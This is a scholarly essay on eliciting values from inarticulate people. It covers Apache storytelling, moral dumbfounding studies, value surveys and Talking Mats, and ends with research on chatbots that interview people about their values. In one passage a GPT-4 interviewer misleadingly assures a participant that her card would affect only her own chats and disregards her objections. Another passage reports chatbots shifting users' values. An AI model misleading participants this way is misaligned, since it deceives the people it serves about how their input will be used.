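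About two weeks later, the young woman was at a birthday party at her grandmother's house, where her grandmother told the guests a story about an Apache policeman who had behaved too much like a white man and made a fool of himself. Like other stories of its kind, it began and ended by naming the place where it had happened. The grandmother did not mention curlers or look for an apology. When the story ended, the young woman got up and went home without speaking. Basso asked whether the young woman was ill, and the grandmother replied that she had shot her with an arrow.

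Western Apache speakers use that image for stories told to correct someone. The listener is supposed to see that the story is about her and work out the rest for herself. Afterwards the place keeps reminding her. Basso met the young woman again about two years later, and she told him she had thrown the curlers away. When they passed the place in the story, he pointed it out. She said she knew it, and that it stalked her every day.

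The grandmother had expressed a judgement of worth so exactly that her granddaughter, the one person it was meant for, understood it at once. Telling a story also left the girl free to respond without being shamed by name in front of guests, which a plain explanation would not have done. An observer who did not know this custom would have heard an old woman tell a story about a policeman and seen a teenager leave a party early. If he had asked the grandmother to list her values, he might have got a short answer and decided that she was inarticulate.

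The same mistake is possible in an interview. Güss recounts how the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Central Asia that cotton grows only where it is hot and dry, and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton could grow there. One man who could not read replied, "I've only been in the Kashgar country," and said he could not speak about places beyond it. Luria took such answers as a sign that people without schooling reasoned from experience rather than in the abstract.

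But when the interviewer pressed him, the man said that cotton would not grow in land that was damp and poor. This was close to the expected conclusion, except that he would not vouch for England. He may have had trouble reasoning from a premise he could not check. He may also have thought that a sensible person does not make claims about countries he has never seen, in which case he failed the test because he held to a standard of honesty.

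Observers can also err by admiring a community so much that they find wisdom in every silence and a moral in every story. Taylor discussed how to avoid both errors in "Understanding and Ethnocentricity", an essay from the early 1980s. He thought an interpreter should look for a language that presents both ways of life as human possibilities, so that comparing them reveals what people in each take for granted. The interpreter should not translate everything into his own culture's terms or simply adopt the other culture's account of itself. In the Apache case, he would compare the grandmother's story with a direct reprimand as two ways of holding someone to a standard, each with its own drawbacks.

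An interpretation like this can be wrong, and the best check is often to go back to the people concerned, as Basso did when he talked to the young woman two years later. She might have thrown the curlers away only to keep the peace with her family, and her grandmother's account could not have ruled that out. Her own remark about the place makes this less likely, because someone who only wanted to avoid trouble would have had no reason to feel reproached by the place when she passed it alone.

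## Recognising a value without being able to explain it, 2000–2020

Basso could go back to the young woman after two years, but most researchers have an hour or less with each person. Some have used that time to argue with people until their reasons ran out, to see whether they would change their minds. Others have asked people to choose among statements, portraits or pictures, then checked whether the choices matched other facts about them, such as what they did years later.

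### Arguing until the reasons run out

The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues made the best-known attempt to argue people out of their reasons. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), an unpublished report, describes their interviews with 31 students at the University of Virginia. In one story used in the interviews, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards.

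The interviewer asked whether what Julie and Mark did was all right and then played devil's advocate. When students mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed out that the pair had used contraception, and when students said that the pair would suffer emotionally, the interviewer replied that the story ruled this out. Some students ended by saying that they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. The share of students who approved rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end, so most of those who disapproved did not change their minds. The psychologists called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons".

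Haidt thought a flash of revulsion produced the judgement and the students looked for reasons only afterwards. If he was right, "I just know it's wrong" might express only an aversion, like a horror of spiders, rather than a value. But a quick feeling can also be a response to a good reason, as Arpaly argued about Huckleberry Finn. An interviewer would have to ask a further question to tell which it was, such as whether the student would be glad to lose the feeling.

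### Reasons the students still had

A simpler explanation is that the students had reasons but the interviewer would not accept them. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, first checked whether people believed the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable four of its claims were, from 0 (not at all) to 100. The claim that the pair would keep their secret averaged 83. The claim that their relationship would not suffer averaged about 25, and the claim that nobody would be worse off averaged 20.

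The same psychologists then interviewed another 28 students, giving them a list of possible reasons and a chance to add their own. Twenty-one disapproved of what Julie and Mark did. The interviewer reminded nearly all of them about the precautions and said it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of them changed their minds, but the average number of reasons they picked from the list fell from about two to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 also chose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, so by the original standard most of them were dumbfounded.

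Yet when the interviewer asked whether they could believe that nobody would be worse off, all 21 said no. Seventeen of them had withdrawn their reasons or claimed to have none while still expecting harm. Once the interviewer pointed this out, all 17 agreed that they should not have given up those reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured to do so, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm would follow.

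The students had even dropped reasons that the argument did not affect. Driving drunk is wrong even when nobody gets hurt, and a student who condemns Julie and Mark for taking a risk can consistently condemn them after hearing that no harm resulted. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) argued in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* that people condemn such acts because they think harm was likely.

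An interviewer could misjudge the farmer in the same way. Suppose the interviewer tells him that the sick ewe will recover tomorrow and the neighbour will lose nothing. If the farmer still says "you just don't", he may look dumbfounded when he only doubts that anyone can promise the ewe will recover.

Royzman and colleagues gave 53 students a series of surveys, weeks apart, to count those who really had no reasons for their disapproval. They set aside everyone who expected harm from what Julie and Mark did, and everyone who thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when it harms nobody. Fourteen students remained, four of whom had disapproved. In follow-up interviews, one of the four explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. Two others saw that their answers conflicted, and each changed one. The fourth kept his disapproval but found no reason for it, so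 the researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53.

That figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than the evidence supports. About a third of the 53 students approved of what Julie and Mark did, so they had no disapproval to defend. Only three students sincerely disapproved and had no reason that the researchers recognised, and one of these was dumbfounded. Three people are too few to show what usually happens when someone has no reasons left to give.

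The figure also depends on counting "it's inherently wrong" as a reason. Haidt and his colleagues had treated statements such as "It's just wrong to do that!" as signs of dumbfounding. Royzman and colleagues treated them as principles stated in everyday language, and found that students who made them were more likely to agree, in a separate survey four weeks later, that breaking a norm can be wrong without harming anyone. The farmer's "you just don't" would therefore count as dumbfounding under Haidt's scoring and as a principle under Royzman's.

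### Better measures of dumbfounding

Estimates of how common moral dumbfounding is vary mainly because researchers count different things. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) noted that nobody had directly replicated the original study, and tried to identify clear signs of dumbfounding. They counted people who admitted having no reason separately from people who only said the act was wrong. They also moved the task from an interview to a computer, where participants selected an answer.

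| Study | What counted as dumbfounding | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original interviews, 2000 | Not approving at the end, whatever reasons remained | 68% |
| Interviews with a list of reasons, 2015 | Choosing "I don't have a strong reason" | 15 of the 21 who disapproved |
| Surveys with follow-up interviews, 2015 | Disapproving while rejecting both harm and a norm as reasons, and staying stuck | 1 of 53 |
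| Computer task, students, 2017 | Admitting to having no reason | 20% |
| Computer task, students, 2017 | The same, or writing only that the act is wrong | 32% |
| Computer task, second sample, 2017 | Admitting to having no reason | 16% |
| Computer task, second sample, 2017 | The same, or writing only that the act is wrong | 24% |

People who did the task on a computer did not have an awkward conversation with a persistent interviewer, and a fair number still said they had no reason. Politeness is therefore unlikely to explain all of the original result.

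In "Reasons or Rationalizations" (2020), the same four psychologists objected to Royzman's way of excluding people, because someone who ticks a reason on a survey may not have based the judgement on it. They excluded only participants who had also written the reason down before seeing it, and in two of the three studies they checked whether participants applied it to other cases, such as boxing. They found dumbfounding again under these stricter standards.

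Asking people to write down their reason is a bad test for inarticulate evaluators, because anyone who cannot state a reason is counted as not having been guided by it. Asking them to judge other cases is fairer, since they need only answer yes or no. But someone who condemns Julie and Mark for risking harm can consistently accept boxing if he thinks its benefits outweigh its risks.

Uhlmann and Zhu found that participants often had trouble saying why a harmless but offensive act was wrong, but were significantly less likely to struggle to justify their judgement of the person who did it. Participants apparently thought that the act revealed something about the person's character. This fits Taylor's view that strong evaluation concerns what sort of person has a given desire. An interviewer who accepts only reasons about harm may miss the reason that matters most to the interviewee.

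Dumbfounding also does not seem limited to Western students. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found it in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. But none of these experiments tested whether an unexplained judgement affects how people live, since few people ever have to act on a case like Julie and Mark's.

### Teenagers and four moral scripts

The American sociologist Stephen Vaisey tested this with teenagers' everyday conduct, using data from the National Study of Youth and Religion. Its researchers surveyed more than 3,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 by telephone in 2002 and 2003, and interviewed 267 of them at length. Many of those interviewed could say little about how they told right from wrong, except that they just knew or that their parents had raised them that way.

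In the telephone survey, they chose from a list. The interviewer asked what they would most likely do if they were unsure what was right in a particular situation, and offered four answers:

- do what would make them feel happy
- do what would help them get ahead
- follow the advice of a parent, teacher or other adult they respected
- do what they thought God or scripture told them was right

Vaisey called these answers moral-cultural scripts. In *Motivation and justification* (2009), he reported that a teenager's choice of answer strongly predicted behaviour about two and a half years later, including drug use, cheating at school and volunteering. He controlled for other possible explanations, such as family background, religious practice, friends and earlier behaviour. The control for earlier behaviour matters most, because a teenager who already smoked marijuana might have picked the answer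 that suited him.

Vaisey compared the two tasks to identifying a criminal. A witness may describe a criminal very badly to a police artist and still pick out the right man in a line-up. Vaisey distinguished a practical mode of thinking, which guides most of what people do, from a discursive mode, which they use to explain themselves. On this model, long interviews mostly test the discursive mode.

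A choice can predict a large difference between groups and still be a poor guide to what each member will do. Suppose 30 per cent of the teenagers who chose happiness later smoked marijuana, against 15 per cent of those who chose God. The first group would be twice as likely to smoke, but most teenagers in both groups would not. The choice may also have predicted behaviour better for some teenagers than for others. A minority with clear convictions could have produced the connection across the whole sample while the least articulate teenagers guessed. Researchers could test this by comparing how well the choice predicted behaviour among fluent and less fluent teenagers.

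The four scripts also do not distinguish strong evaluators from weak ones. A girl who does what makes her happy may only be weighing her wants, or she may think that being true to herself is a higher way to live. A boy who follows his teacher's advice may respect her judgement or want to stay out of trouble. Vaisey's result is good evidence that something the teenagers could recognise but not explain was connected with their conduct, but weaker evidence that it was a judgement of worth.

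### Young adults who struggled with moral questions

Christian Smith, who directed the same study, drew a gloomier conclusion from later interviews. *Lost in Transition* (2011), which he wrote with colleagues, draws on 230 interviews with Americans aged 18 to 23. About a third of them did not know what makes anything right or wrong. When asked to describe a moral dilemma they had faced, two-thirds either had no answer or described a problem that Smith did not consider moral, such as whether they could afford an apartment or had enough coins for a parking meter. He blamed the adults and schools that had never taught them to think about moral questions.

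Some of these answers may only show that people understood "moral dilemma" to mean a hard decision. A person who says he has never had a moral dilemma may remember a minute later that he once had to choose between reporting a friend and lying for him. Interviewers might have learned more by asking people about a time when they had felt ashamed or had thought badly of someone.

This objection does not answer Smith's other concern, that people without moral language cannot examine what they have picked up or discuss it with those who disagree. A young woman might be reliably honest and still have no answer to a friend who tells her that cheating is a personal choice. Vaisey's result suggests that many inarticulate young people have moral commitments of some kind, but they might still be better off with words for them.

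### Whether talk is cheap

Many sociologists rely on long interviews, and some thought Vaisey had underrated them. Allison Pugh replied in "What Good Are Interviews for Thinking about Culture?" (2013) that a skilled interviewer listens for more than people's stated principles. She also notices how they want to appear, the jokes and metaphors they use, what they seem to feel, and what Pugh called meta-feelings, meaning how people feel about their feelings. A man who has lost his job may say that companies owe nobody anything, and then seem embarrassed that he is still angry. His anger suggests he expected loyalty, and his embarrassment suggests he thinks he shouldn't have.

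Meta-feelings are close to what Taylor was looking for, because someone who is ashamed of being envious is judging a desire. Pugh's method can therefore pick up signs of strong evaluation that Vaisey's list of four answers cannot. But the method depends heavily on the interviewer. One interviewer may hear a joke as bitter and another may hear it as good-humoured, and neither can check that interpretation as easily as Vaisey could check his against later behaviour. People who rarely joke or show emotion in front of strangers also give the interviewer less to interpret, so the method may still have a fluency bias.

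Vaisey replied in 2014 that he had never thought interviews useless. He wanted evidence that what an interviewer hears is connected with what people do.

In "Talk Is Cheap" (2014), Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan doubted that interviews or surveys could show how people behave. They coined the term "attitudinal fallacy" for the mistake of inferring behaviour from what people say. In their view, behaviour depends heavily on the situation, so researchers need to observe it directly.

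The classic example of the gap between what people say and what they do is a 1934 study by the American sociologist Richard LaPiere. He travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of some 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. He later wrote to ask the same places whether they accepted Chinese guests, and more than nine in ten of those that replied said no. The comparison is not quite fair, because whoever answered the letters may not have been the person at the desk, and the letters asked about Chinese guests in general, not a well-dressed couple arriving with a white professor. Still, the replies were a poor guide to how the couple had been treated.

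Vaisey answered that such a gap does not make attitudes useless. Suppose everybody claims to give twice as much to charity as they do. All their answers are false, but the people who claim to give the most still give the most. For many purposes, attitudes are useful if differences in what people say match differences in what they do. In 1995 the psychologist Stephen Kraus had combined 88 studies of attitudes and behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.38, which means that attitudes accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

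Watching people also has limits, because several motives could explain the farmer's twenty years of honest sales. Wuthnow (2011) pointed out in *Taking Talk Seriously*, an article about the study of religion, that talking is itself one of the ways people act. When the farmer tells his son "not that either", he is upholding a standard as well as describing one.

### Answers that return to the same place

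If people's choices in a survey express lasting values, they should also stay the same over time. Converse had found that many opinions did not, but two interviews are not enough to tell whether someone has changed his mind or just gave an odd answer once. Kevin Kiley and Vaisey used three interviews, each two years apart, in "Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data" (2020). They compared the same people's answers to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a large American survey.

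Two models give different explanations for why a person's answers change over time. In the active updating model, people change their views in response to events and keep the new view until something changes it again. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed position, and their answers vary around it because of mood, wording or chance.

The two models differ in how closely answers in the first and third interviews should correlate. Suppose answers two years apart correlate at 0.6. If people are updating, the first answer affects the third only through the second, so the correlation across four years falls to 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If people have settled dispositions, the first answer is as good a guide to the fixed position as the second, so the correlation across four years is still 0.6.

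The results were mixed, but for most questions they pointed more towards settled dispositions. Most of the changes did not last, though lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people, and on matters in the public eye or behaviour that others can see.

People whose answers vary may therefore still hold a settled position, though this pattern, like the averages of many questions, does not show that all of them do. That position may also be a lasting preference rather than a value.

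### Portraits in place of abstract words

Picking values from a list helps only if people understand the items. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz learned this from his own survey, which he had used in dozens of countries since the late 1980s. It lists more than fifty values, each with a short explanation, such as "creativity (uniqueness, imagination)". People rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from –1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance).

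Schwartz's theory sorts values into ten broad types, including power, pleasure, tradition and concern for others' welfare, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring types go together, so someone who cares about tradition tends to care about conformity too. Opposite types conflict, as tradition does with a love of excitement. People's answers formed roughly this pattern in most countries, but not in about 5 per cent of samples, which came mainly from sub-Saharan Africa, India, Malaysia and rural areas of poorer countries.

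People in those places may have organised their values differently, or they may have found it hard to rate abstract nouns on a nine-point scale. To find out which, Schwartz and colleagues (2001), in "Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values", replaced the nouns with short descriptions of people. One describes a man who thinks that new ideas and creativity are important and who "likes to do things in his own original way". The respondent says how much this man is like him, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", without having to think about values as such.

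| Sample | Number of people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa, representative | 3,210 | Close to the predicted circle |
| Italy, representative | 5,867 | Close to the predicted circle |
| Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14 | 840 | Close to the predicted circle |
| Israeli students, who took both versions | 200 | Scores for the same value agreed across versions |

The researchers also found that people's scores were related to their background, attitudes and behaviour as the theory predicted. The South African and Ugandan results make it more likely that the older list survey had failed in such places because of its format. They are not conclusive, because the people who did well on the portraits were not the same people who had done badly on the list. The Israeli students took both versions, but they were educated, and the list already worked for people like them. The clearest test would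 have been to give both versions to the same group of people with little schooling.

Given a portrait of a man who never hides a fault from a buyer, the farmer could answer "very much like me" without having to say why. But the man who lives by comfort could be just as sure that he resembles someone who enjoys the pleasures of life. Schwartz's portraits describe what people want, like or find important, but not whether they would think it a fault to stop doing so. A portrait could include this, for example by describing a woman who would be ashamed if she no longer minded about cheating, or a man who would happily give up his favourite pastime if his tastes changed. Recognition tasks can therefore be used to study strong evaluation, though the best-known ones were not designed for it.

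In 2010, Anna Döring and colleagues turned the portraits into pictures for younger children. The Picture-Based Value Survey for Children has twenty pictures, two for each of Schwartz's ten types of value. Children sort the pictures by how important each is in their lives, and can put only a few at the top and bottom. Döring, Schwartz and colleagues later used the survey with about 3,000 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries. The answers formed a pattern similar to adults', which would be unlikely if the children had placed the pictures at random.

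A child might still put a picture at the top because it looks cheerful or because a teacher is watching. The similar pattern shows that children were responding to what the pictures meant, but it is weaker evidence of whether they live by what they choose.

### Picture cards for people with dementia

Some adults cannot manage even a short portrait. Joan Murphy, a Scottish speech and language therapist, began developing a method called Talking Mats at the University of Stirling in the 1990s. An interviewer lays out a textured mat with a scale along the top, often marked with pictures for "happy", "unsure" and "unhappy". The interviewer chooses a topic, such as daily activities, and hands over cards one at a time, each with a simple picture of an option such as music or going out. The interviewer asks how the person feels about each option, and the person puts the card under the part of the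 scale that fits. At the end they look over the mat together, the person can move any card, and the interviewer photographs the mat as a record.

The method divides a hard question into easy ones. A person who loses track of a long sentence may still follow "How do you feel about this?" with the picture in her hand. The cards already on the mat also remind her what she has said.

Murphy and colleagues (2010) tested Talking Mats with 31 people at various stages of dementia. Each took part in an ordinary conversation, a structured conversation on the same topic and a conversation with Talking Mats. The researchers judged from recordings how well the person understood and kept to the subject, and how well the interviewer could understand the person's views. Talking Mats did better than either kind of conversation. Murphy and Oliver (2013) later compared it with how 18 pairs of people with dementia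 and their family carers usually discussed daily life. Both groups felt more involved when they used the mat, and more satisfied with the result.

These studies are small, and the raters could see from the recordings which method was in use, so their hopes for the mat could have influenced their ratings. An understandable answer may also be temporary, as a person who puts "music" under "happy" today may put it under "unhappy" tomorrow. Repeating the session on another day, with the cards in a different order, is a sensible check.

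The usual scale also measures liking. Mrs. Rogoff, the cook who became upset when her housekeeper took over the kitchen, could have put a picture of cooking under "happy", but so could someone who only enjoyed the smell. She would need other cards to show that she took pride in cooking. One might show someone else cooking in her kitchen, and a second might show a failed meal. If she put both firmly under "unhappy", even when somebody else would eat the meal, an interviewer would have some reason to think that she judged herself as a cook.

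### Answers that the menu supplies

Offering people answers creates errors that asking them to answer in their own words does not, such as acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer reads out. Gerhard Lenski and John Leggett showed in 1960 how it can be mistaken for opinion. They asked people in Detroit whether they agreed that it was hardly fair to bring children into the world, given how the future looked, and whether they agreed that children born today had a wonderful future ahead. Some people agreed with both, and those with less education or lower social status did so more often. Lenski and Leggett thought these people were deferring to a middle-class interviewer.

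A recognition task can also have a fluency bias. A woman who finds a question confusing may say yes to be polite, and her answer will look clearer than silence would. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing each rating with the person's average. If one man rates honesty 6 and pleasure 5, and another rates them 3 and 2, both put honesty half a point above their own average and pleasure half a point below. The correction removes the effect of the first man's habit of giving high ratings, but if he really cares more about both values, it removes that difference too.

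Making people rank the options, as Döring did, prevents them from agreeing with everything. But it may force them to draw distinctions they would reject. Sartre's young man would have to put either his mother or the Resistance first, and the ranking would not show that he felt bound by both.

People may also choose an option because it sounds good. Rest put pompous nonsense in his test of moral judgement to catch them, but meaningful options can also sound flattering. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), the American researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described asking people what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of answers, 61.5 per cent chose it, but 4.6 per cent gave an answer of that kind when people had to use their own words.

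The two percentages are compatible with two explanations. Most parents may have valued independent thought all along but been unable to say so without a reminder, or few may have considered it before they saw it on the list, where it sounded better than "to obey". Observing the parents at home would help to decide between these explanations. If those who chose independent thought were more patient than other parents when their children argued with them, they probably valued it already; otherwise, they probably got the answer from the list.

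A survey's list of values can also leave out what people care about most. In the 1980s the psychologist Michael Bond suspected that surveys written by Westerners had done this, so he asked Chinese scholars to name values that mattered in their tradition. From these he and his colleagues made a list of forty, including thrift, persistence and having a sense of shame, and gave it to students in 22 countries. Much of what they found matched an earlier survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, but one group of values, including thrift and persistence, matched nothing in his results. People in many countries differed on these values, which nobody had noticed because earlier surveys had left them out.

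Adding an "other" box is a poor remedy, because a person has to find words to fill it, and those who most need a menu are the least able to do that. Talking Mats interviewers keep blank cards for people to add something of their own, but a person who has lost many of her words may need someone else (for Mrs. Rogoff, probably Fran) to guess what belongs on the card.

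## Asking people for their values through AI, 2023–2026

Fran could guess what belonged on Mrs. Rogoff's blank card because she had spent a long time in her kitchen. A chatbot can also offer words to someone who cannot find them, but it usually knows the person only from a short typed conversation. Since 2023, researchers have used chatbots to interview people about their values and to guess their values from everyday talk. These chatbots run on language models, which are programs that learn to write by processing large amounts of text.

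A chatbot could help inarticulate people by doing the drafting for them. It could also leave them worse off, because its only information about their lives is what they type.

### From a dilemma to a values card

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, described a method called moral graph elicitation. They wanted AI companies to train their systems on values that the public endorses, and thought most statements of principle were too vague for this. They tried the method on 500 Americans who matched the country's population in age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the trial (Meaning Alignment Institute, *OpenAI x DFT*).

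Participants first chose one of three requests that someone might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Participants typed what they thought ChatGPT should consider in its reply. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, then asked what they paid attention to when making similar choices.

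The interviewer had several ways to help people who got stuck. If someone gave a slogan or a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protected. If that failed, it could ask for a story from their own life or about someone they admired. These are sensible questions for inarticulate people. The farmer who says "you just don't" might have nothing to say about honesty in general but still be able to describe the day a neighbour offered to buy his sick ewe.

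GPT-4 turned a participant's answers into a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. For example, the card "Igniting Curiosity" listed moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. If an earlier card seemed to mean the same as the new one, the system showed the participant the earlier card instead.

After approving a card, participants read three stories written by GPT-4, each about a fictional person who moved from one card's value to another's, and judged whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers linked the two cards. The resulting network, or moral graph, had 85 values and 100 links. Half the participants finished within fifteen minutes.

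| Step | What the participant supplied | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | A choice among three | Nothing, because the researchers had set the dilemmas |
| Chat | Answers in his or her own words | Questions, and summaries of the answers |
| Card | Nothing | The wording, or a matching card from someone else's chat |
| Approval | A yes, or a request for changes | Changes to the wording |
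| Comparison | Yes, no or not sure | Three stories about people whose values changed |

The chat is therefore a production task, while approval and comparison are mostly recognition tasks. *Our Tech*, a description of the method, presents the cards as a format people can use to recognise their own values.

Klingefjord and colleagues credit Taylor with their basic definition of values as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check whether it is open and whether it is intimate enough for a real conversation. In their view, only the wish for intimacy expresses a value. Edelman has written elsewhere that strong evaluation is close to what he means by a value, although he means something practical that need not be moral.

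Klingefjord and colleagues' definition is broader than Taylor's idea of strong evaluation. A man who takes the éclair for its taste is not using it as a means to anything else, but he evaluates it only weakly. The definition also requires that the person see attending to such things as part of living well, which rules out the éclair but perhaps not the warm flat of the man who lives by comfort. To find out whether he evaluates the flat strongly, the chatbot would have to ask whether he would think it a fault to stop caring about warmth.

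### What the trial showed

Of the participants, 97 per cent got a card and 89.1 per cent felt that the process represented them well. These are good results, but the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, so most of them were probably used to typing answers to a stranger's questions. The sample matched the population in age, sex and politics, but not necessarily in schooling or fluency.

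A high average can also hide frequent failures in a small group. Three per cent of 500 participants is fifteen people. If fifty participants had great trouble expressing themselves and all fifteen failures were among them, the method would have failed three in ten of the people who most needed help, and the overall figure would still be 97 per cent.

The comparison step may help people who cannot describe their values more than the interview does, because they can support a card that came from another person's chat. The ranking also passes support along a chain, so if people judge card B wiser than card A, and card C wiser than card B, card C benefits from both judgements. A card called "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top of the abortion rankings in this way. It was the most common card among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion.

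This resembles Taylor's view that a good becomes available to a whole culture once some of its members express it. One articulate farmer could produce a card about honest dealing, and a hundred inarticulate ones could recognise it. But people cannot vote for a value that nobody managed to express in the chat.

Klingefjord and colleagues said in 2024 that they were training a model on a larger moral graph. Edelman, Lowe and several others have since argued in *Full-Stack Alignment* that institutions, as well as AI systems, need better ways of representing what people value.

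### Guessing values from casual conversation

People have to explain themselves in an interview about values, but they also reveal what they care about when they complain about work or describe their weekend. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested whether a language model could find values in this kind of talk. Twenty people aged 20 to 29 chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot instructed to behave like a good friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each.

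The participants also completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, which covers nineteen values. A model then read each person's chats and predicted that person's answers on the same six-point scale. On average, 30.1 per cent of its predictions matched exactly and 63.6 per cent came within one point. The predicted and actual ratings correlated at about 0.58.

The figure of 63.6 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who rolled a die to predict an answer of 2, 3, 4 or 5 would come within one point half the time. A model can also score well by predicting what most people in a group say. For freedom of thought, nearly 75 per cent of the predictions came within one point, but a statistic that corrects for chance agreement was only 0.01, where 0 means no better than chance. The model's predictions apparently reflected that these young people prized independent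 thinking, but not which of them prized it more. The model did better on humility, where the statistic was 0.48.

The model tended to overstate how much people valued autonomy and understate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this came from its training data. The conversations could also have contributed, because people tell a friend about choices they are struggling with and rarely mention customs they have never thought of breaking. The farmer might chat for a month about prices and weather without mentioning that he doesn't cheat his neighbours.

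One participant had rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. In other cases the model inferred values that participants had not named. It correctly gave another participant a 5 for national security, based on his interest in strategy games, his reading about the dangers of AI and his plans for law school. But it also inferred that someone cared little about wealth, partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab.

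When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, fifteen preferred the chart from the questionnaire and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised she had misread some of the questions. Another thought Koreans like her tended to pick answers in the middle of the scale. The study therefore measured how well the model reproduced people's questionnaire answers, which is not quite the same as how well it found their values.

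Several participants chatted in languages other than English. When the model wrote answers on their behalf, it sometimes gave the right opinion but phrased it in a way they never would. An Italian speaker, for example, complained of fake-sounding slang. Getting someone's voice wrong is a smaller problem than getting their values wrong if the answers are only used to count opinions, but it becomes more serious if the model writes to other people in their name. Everyone in the study was also proficient in English, so we can learn little from the results about people who would struggle to chat at all.

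### Whether people approve any fluent draft

When a model drafts a statement of people's values, they don't have to find the words themselves. Someone who could never have written "readily update my views" may know at once whether it describes him. But people may accept any draft that sounds thoughtful and roughly right, especially if they doubt their own ability with words.

Yun and colleagues also showed participants four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, including three questions the participants had written. A model had written the answers, basing one on the person's chats, one on their questionnaire scores, one on random values and one on values opposite to theirs. The participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6.

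| Basis of the model's answer | Average rating on participants' own questions |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.70 |
| Opposite values | 2.27 |

Participants rejected answers based on values opposite to their own, so people do not approve every fluent draft. But answers based on random values still scored slightly above the middle of the scale, and some participants said these were agreeable and general enough to fit almost anyone. People may therefore approve a bland card even if they would reject a wrong one. These participants were also young and mostly well educated, so less confident people might accept more.

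A good explanation can make a model's wrong guess about a person's values more convincing. One man who had rated his country's security 5 read the model's reasons for rating it 2 and replied, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he had because the model's reasons sounded plausible.

A transcript from the moral graph trial shows that asking for changes is not always enough to correct a draft. A Christian participant began by writing that abortion was murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she described a time in college when she had thought she was pregnant. She said she would have had an abortion then, but had since changed her mind. The chatbot had got her to move from what looked like a slogan to her own experience, as its designers intended.

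GPT-4 then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help people keep to their religious beliefs. She approved it only for Christians, explaining that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists to follow their faith would violate hers. The chatbot assured her that the card would only affect how ChatGPT dealt with her. This was misleading, because the researchers were collecting cards to guide a model for many people. She repeated that she agreed "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value. The transcript shows no revised card.

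The card also listed feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she had not mentioned, and left out the fear and worry she had mentioned. She objected clearly and persistently but could not get her objection onto the card. A less articulate participant might have said yes the first time and been counted as satisfied.

The stories in the comparison step have a similar weakness, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people. One way to test this would be to reverse some of the stories. In the trial, participants thought a person who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser. If a different group said the same just as often about someone who moved from curiosity to discipline,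 the judgement would have come from the storytelling.

Researchers could test the cards in the same way by sometimes showing people a well-written card for a value close to, but different from, their own. Someone who had talked about honesty might see a card about loyalty to neighbours. If less fluent people accepted these decoys more often, their approval would be weaker evidence that a card was right.

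### A conversation that changes the answer

Even an accurate card may record something the conversation produced. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people who faced real dilemmas. After each of three dilemmas, the participants filled in a version of Schwartz's questionnaire. While considering the second dilemma, most talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed text the researchers prepared from all three models' output.

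The researchers had told the chatbots to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any values. Even so, participants who had chatted put more weight on personal concerns, such as achievement, relative to social ones than participants who had only read. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, a small to moderate effect, and it had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much their answers moved, so asking participants whether they trusted it would not identify those who were affected.

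A shift that fades within one task looks more like a passing change of emphasis than the deeper understanding that Taylor hoped articulation would bring. A card that someone approves at the end of a chat could preserve that emphasis long after the person has lost it. Asking people to review the card a week later would be an easy precaution.

### Worse answers for less fluent people

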